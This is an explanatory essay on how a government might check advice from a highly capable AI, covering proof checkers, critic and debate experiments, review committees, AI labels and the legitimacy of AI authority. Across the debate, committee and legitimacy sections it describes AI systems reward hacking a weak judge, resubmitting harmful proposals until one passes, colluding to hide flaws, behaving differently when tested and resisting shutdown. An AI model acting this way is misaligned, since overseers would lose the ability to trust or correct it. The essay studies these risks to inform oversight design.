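Mathematicians can check proofs in a similar way. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Readers then have to trust the checker but not the author, though they still have to read exactly what the author proved. Suppose the health ministry's AI proves that its bed lists never exceed the hospitals' capacity. The proof is worthless if its definition of capacity includes a ward that closed last year.

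Direct checking works only for requirements that people can state precisely. A program can confirm that a list of hospital bed assignments includes every patient and never assigns two people to the same bed, but it can't confirm that the list is fair.

### A second adviser

For questions like fairness, the ministry could get a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested this by showing people second opinions beside an AI's recommendations. People then followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more often when it was right. Whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI made no detectable difference. A second opinion on its own seems to make people more doubtful of the AI without making them much better at telling when it is wrong.

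A second adviser who explains what is wrong with the first one's answer may help more. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong AI model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The judge always received the solver's defence of its answer, and in some runs it also received a critic's response.

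The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score combines how well the judge recognised right and wrong answers, and it rose mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judge also checked the solution much less once it had the critic's opinion, and summarised that opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, an organisation could test whether the critic spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge keeps checking for itself.

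The ministry would also want a critic with no stake in the adviser's success. A second copy of the same AI might share the adviser's aims, and a rival company's model might make some of the same mistakes if both were trained on mostly the same text.

### Two AIs before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI judges. They hoped exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so the judge could find the truth even if it couldn't work it out alone.

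Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not read. The AI debaters could read and quote the stories, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the single adviser became more persuasive.

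Two later experiments tested people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and selected its 507 participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

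| Human judges in | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (unaided judges as "before") | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, when the single adviser argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge kept it only 49% of the time.

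The last row is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, so the true accuracy after a debate could be from about 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also began ten points below the single-adviser group. A group that starts low partly through bad luck tends to improve when asked again, so the debates may not explain all of the improvement.

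Results with AI judges were more mixed. In the science-fiction experiment, they were right 48% of the time alone, 54% with one adviser and 76% with a debate. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine kinds of task and found that when the judge already had all the information, debate still beat a single adviser but was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Much of the gain in the science-fiction experiment probably came from debaters passing on facts that the judge couldn't see.

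In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%, but lowered a small open model's accuracy from 72% to 48%. That drop is a reason for caution among developers, who would like AI to do the judging because people are slow and expensive.

Developers could also use debate while training a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. When a critic attacked each solution, accuracy reached about 75% and held up for much longer. Training with an answer key, a form of direct checking, reached about 77%.

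In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain difficult points. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

A superintelligence would be much harder to check. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the supervised AI grew stronger. In the experiments with human judges, the researchers also assigned one debater to defend the truth. But two copies of the ministry's AI might both want the ministry to hand over drug purchasing, and then neither would have a reason to tell the judge what was wrong with the idea.

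### Several people's consent

If people can't be sure that a judge is right, they can at least require several judges to agree before anyone takes an irreversible step. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence on how groups should decide. The majority vote of people's separate judgements was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate didn't improve accuracy.

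Discussion made some panels of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When three copies did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave way 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. In panels that mixed different models, lone judges gave way more often when they were wrong. A committee guarding an irreversible decision should therefore probably include different kinds of people and record their votes before they talk.

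Requiring everyone to agree also blocks some good proposals, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model of second opinions. The ministry could accept this for the few decisions it can't undo, because it can reconsider a good proposal later. It would also have to limit how many times the AI can resubmit a proposal. Suppose each of five independent reviewers approves 40% of harmful proposals, so all five approve only about 1%. If the AI submitted 50 versions of a harmful proposal and the reviewers judged each one independently, the chance that at least one got through would be about 40%.

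### Whether a label helps

Labelling advice as AI-written is much easier than any of these methods. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI, others that it was a human expert, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference to that shift, although nearly everyone believed the label.

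In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on posts containing AI-generated images did reduce belief in the posts' claims, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. It makes sense that labels would matter more for images than for arguments, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Warnings about an AI's faults have a limited effect too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a banner saying that a chatbot was prone to flattery. People trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective, but its advice influenced them about as much as before. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people a chatbot's secret instructions protected them much more, although developers can't disclose a hidden aim that they don't know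 about.

### Where results come late

Checking is hardest in strategy, politics and long-range forecasting. Suppose an adviser is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions. People would need about 37 independent forecasts to distinguish it reasonably reliably from a coin flip. A government that makes one major strategic decision a year would need 37 years. It could ask 37 questions about the next decade at once, but it would still wait ten years for the answers. The forecasts also might not be independent, because a single war or recession could determine many of the answers.

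Nobody can rerun a decade with different advice to compare the results. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence's own actions would change the conditions under which people judged it. It might also understand their measures of success better than they did, and could steer the results towards whatever they measured.

Researchers could score the judges in the debate experiments only on questions with known answers, so the results can't show how well debate works on questions without them. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that debate is useful where no program can check the answer.

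People can sometimes divide a strategic question into parts they can check. If an adviser recommends a new trade policy, a government could ask it to predict both next month's prices and the state of the economy in 2040. The government could try the policy in one region, or begin with steps it can reverse. These checks would catch a bad theory of trade, but they wouldn't reveal an adviser that planned to mislead people only on the final step. Some decisions, such as whether to go to war, also can't be tried on a small scale.

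### Competitors who don't check

The most practical objection to this checking is that careful organisations will lose to careless ones. Governments face the same pressure. Mills reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

A rule can require all competitors to check their AIs' advice, so that a careful company doesn't lose its market to one that skips the checks. Drug companies, for example, all have to run clinical trials before selling a medicine. But the fine has to make breaking the rule unprofitable. If skipping checks earns a company an extra 3% of its revenue each year, and inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 15% of revenue. Inspectors also have to be able to verify that the checks were done. They can confirm that a second person signed a recommendation,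 but it's much harder to tell whether that person read it.

Agreement is harder still between countries, which have no common inspector. Even within the technology industry, calls for a coordinated AI slowdown divided companies, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported in September. Cheaper checks would help, because a company gains less by cheating when honest checking costs little. A proof checker or a single critique costs much less than a committee that has to read everything.

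### Could a superintelligence have legitimate authority?

Even if people could check a superintelligence's advice well enough to use it, they might not be justified in letting it govern them. Rost considers an AI with a limited mandate, such as monitoring compliance with treaties. Human institutions can override or dissolve it and must regularly renew its authority. Rost assumes the AI at least tries to do its job, so the problems identified in the analysis would remain even if researchers had solved alignment.

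Rost applies six requirements that political theorists and AI researchers place on power.

| Requirement | Difficulty with a superintelligence | What a solution needs |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can follow the reasons for decisions (legitimacy) | The reasoning may exceed what any human can follow | New political theory |
| People can effectively contest power over them (non-domination) | It could interfere at will, even if it never did | New political theory |
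| Authority stays at the lowest level that can do the job (subsidiarity) | It does almost everything better, so its mandate keeps growing | Better institutions, such as independent review that enforces its limits |
| Government survives the failure of one part (resilience) | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions, such as several AIs that check one another |
| Overseers can demand explanations and impose penalties (accountability) | They may be unable to judge the explanations | Mainly technical progress |
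| People can correct it or shut it down (corrigibility) | It may be able to resist | Mainly technical progress |

The non-domination requirement comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person treats them kindly, as a gentle master might treat a slave. A government can usually reduce such power by rewriting an official's mandate or appointing somebody else. Neither step works if the power comes from a difference in ability.

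Rost also argues that the safeguards would weaken together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one. With a superintelligence, people would need to evaluate it independently to follow its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions. If they can't, they lose all three safeguards at once, just as a committee loses the benefit of having five members if they all follow the same expert.

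The legitimacy problem may be less severe than Rost suggests, because some answers, such as mathematical proofs or the factors of a large number, can be very hard to find but easy to check. Rost assumes that an AI would lose its advantage if it had to give reasons people could follow, but in some fields it might keep much of that advantage while still justifying its answers. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes. That would allow it to allocate hospital beds but rule out much of foreign policy, where some people would most want its help.

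### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing about such limits in public in November 2026. Mills described an argument that Amodei and others had made in various forms for handing decisions to AI. According to this argument, if an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

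Amodei said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that made the decisions worse.

We can judge self-driving cars by their record because they make millions of similar journeys, their crashes are public, and regulators can withdraw the software. None of this would be true of an economy run by AI, and a good driving record would be as little evidence about how AI would run one as the bed lists are about drug purchasing.

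Rival executives objected to the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept one. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. His colleague Dean Ball said that expecting one was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there welcomed it.

Amodei replied that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's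 reply did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

Both sides are selling systems that automate more and more work, and both say people should supervise them, so they disagree less than it appears from the headlines. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for a single decision, but a government could hand over a thousand tasks one at a time. Rost describes legislatures doing this rationally, each time because the AI had done the last task so well. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears a similar result in which nobody understands finance or politics any more.

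The companies have also written rules for their models. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Under the new version, models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September, ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

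Microsoft's rule about failing is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can give a model tasks that it can finish only by breaking a rule and count how often it stops. But a strategic AI that recognised the test would also stop during it. These rules also apply to the models, not to customers, so they wouldn't keep the ministry's committee reading its bed lists.
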